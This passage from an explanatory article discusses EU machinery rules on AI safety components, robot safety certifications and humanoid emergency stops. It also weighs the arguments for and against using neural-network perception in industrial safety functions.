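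The European Union requires machines that do count as self-evolving to stay within their defined task and movement space and to be correctable at any time. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records could supply much of the evidence missing from the accident reports described earlier. But the rule provides for their use only to show compliance when an authority asks, so it gives injured workers and researchers no right to see them.

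### The AI requirements postponed to 2028

The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply to AI safety components in machinery. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act.

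In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection in the meantime. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

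The objection is partly right. The Machinery Regulation does not yet have an equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data and quality management, and nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry them over. But the requirements on movement space and record-keeping apply from January 2027 to systems that count as self-evolving. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules from August 2027 to August 2028 for the products that remain under it. If the Commission meets its deadline, any rules it carries over will apply to machinery no later than that.

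### What a fenceless certificate covers

Some manufacturers sell fast robots that can work without a fence, and advertise them as both AI-powered and safety-certified. The two claims may refer to different parts of the product.

According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the test company SGS Fimko has certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at performance level d. Mantis says its "Physical AI" lets the arm move at high speed near people. It describes the detection system as range-based but doesn't say in the announcement whether the system uses a neural network. A range-based system doesn't need one, since ordinary software can slow the arm whenever anything comes closer than a set distance.

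The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, which applies only to the robot. The company that installs the arm still has to assess the gripper, the load and the rest of the cell under Part 2. The arm has a reach of 90 cm and can move at up to 10 m/s, so at top speed it would cover its whole reach in 0.09 seconds. It must therefore slow down long before anyone gets close. A buyer can't tell from level d how often the sensor fails to detect a person in time.

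FreeMove doesn't need a network to recognise people, and only the radar sensor in Algorized's system is certified.

A buyer can check what a safety rating covers by asking the manufacturer for the certificate and test report. These should state the certified functions, the software version, the smallest and darkest object in the detection tests, and the response time. Sometimes performance level d applies only to the stop input, meaning that the robot reliably stops when it receives a signal. If an unrated camera sends that signal, the complete function is also unrated.

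### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine is safe once it has stopped and its power is cut, but a walking humanoid falls over without power. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. They built the light-curtain cell described earlier to find out how much of the safety chain could still meet existing standards.

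A Unitree G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m space mostly enclosed by a conveyor. When something broke the light curtain on the open side, a safety controller radioed the robot to come to a balanced standstill.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety input registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
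| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The researchers give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio link takes its usual time. If the link takes its limit of 192 ms, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person. The light curtain would therefore have to stand well outside such a small cell, or the robot would have to stay at the far end of the cell.

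The stop takes so long partly because the robot may have one foot in the air when the command arrives, and it has to put that foot down before it can stand still. A humanoid can also fall if it stops too abruptly.

Existing methods can rate everything from the light curtain to the controller's output. On the ordinary machine in the Siemens example, two contactors then cut the power. On the humanoid, balancing software replaces the contactors. This software has no established failure rate, and the computer that receives the stop command isn't safety-rated. The complete function therefore has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

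Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed upright. This result is still compatible with a fall in as many as 22% of stops. They left the stopping distances and the rate of false stops for a later study.

They tentatively compare the balanced standstill to a Category 1 stop, in which the machine halts under control and then loses power. A robot that needs power to stay upright looks more like Category 2, in which the power stays on, but the usual standard for emergency stops accepts only Categories 0 and 1. The European Union allows stops that leave the motors powered when operation requires it, if the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. It also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, which is a reason not to simply cut a humanoid's power.

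### The case for keeping networks out

The strongest argument for keeping learned perception out of safety functions is the lack of evidence that it misses people rarely enough. If level d's limit of one failure in a million hours also applied to misses, a cell with ten encounters an hour could miss only one person in 10 million encounters. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million encounters without a miss to support that figure.

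Ding and colleagues left the humanoid's own laser-based system for stopping at obstacles out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or its independence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults at the three most demanding of its four safety levels.

Keeping the network out of the safety function also makes the safety case simpler to check. An assessor can measure a scanner's range and response time in an afternoon, and updating the planner won't change either one.

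### The case for letting them in

Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety sensors are "semantically blind". A scanner can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous action. It therefore stops the robot when there is no danger and keeps it running in some dangerous situations. They want safety systems to check distance and also look for unusual objects and behaviour, such as someone falling towards the robot. Their main benchmark covers only the distance check, so the benefits of the other checks are still only proposed.

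Some safety functions seem to require recognition. A forklift that braked for everything in front of it could never pick up a pallet, so automatic braking for pedestrians has to distinguish people from goods. When a person and a robot arm share a workbench, the permitted speed depends on which part of the body is near the arm, and a sensor that measures only distance can't distinguish a hand from a head.

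The design by Huang and colleagues also contains an error that has nothing to do with neural networks in the camera. They used a language model to help turn ISO 13849-1 into a formula, for engineers to verify. The robot may keep moving as long as

d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

where d is the distance to the person, v_max the highest speed at which the two approach each other, T_stop the time for sensing and computing, and d_brake the robot's braking distance. For the example arm from the section on dangerous movements, this gives 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.49 m. The arm actually needs 0.89 m before any allowance for measurement error, because the person keeps walking for the 0.3 seconds it takes to brake. The formula leaves most of that distance out, so even a network that never missed anyone would stop this arm too late.

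### What the network is allowed to change

Much of the disagreement disappears if the network can only add protection. Suppose a scanner guards the cell and a camera can also slow the arm when it detects a hand near the gripper. If the camera misses the hand, the worker is no worse off than without it. But added protection can still make people less safe if they come to rely on it. A forklift driver who trusts an automatic brake may check behind boxes less carefully, and a factory may replace a guard with a camera that was only meant to assist.

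Companies have more to gain when the network can relax a limit, for instance by letting the arm run fast when the network detects nobody nearby. If the network misses a worker, that worker loses protection they would otherwise have had, so the case for keeping networks out of safety functions applies in full.

Some functions fall between these two cases because a mistake can cause only a minor injury. An example is a light arm with a blunt gripper whose certified speed limit rules out serious harm, and a network that slows it further near people to prevent bruises. If the risk assessment leads to level a and the same limit applies to misses, the network is allowed to miss at most one person in 100,000 encounters. Supporting a claim that it meets this limit takes 300,000 encounters without a miss, which 30 cells with 100 encounters each per day could collect in 100 days.
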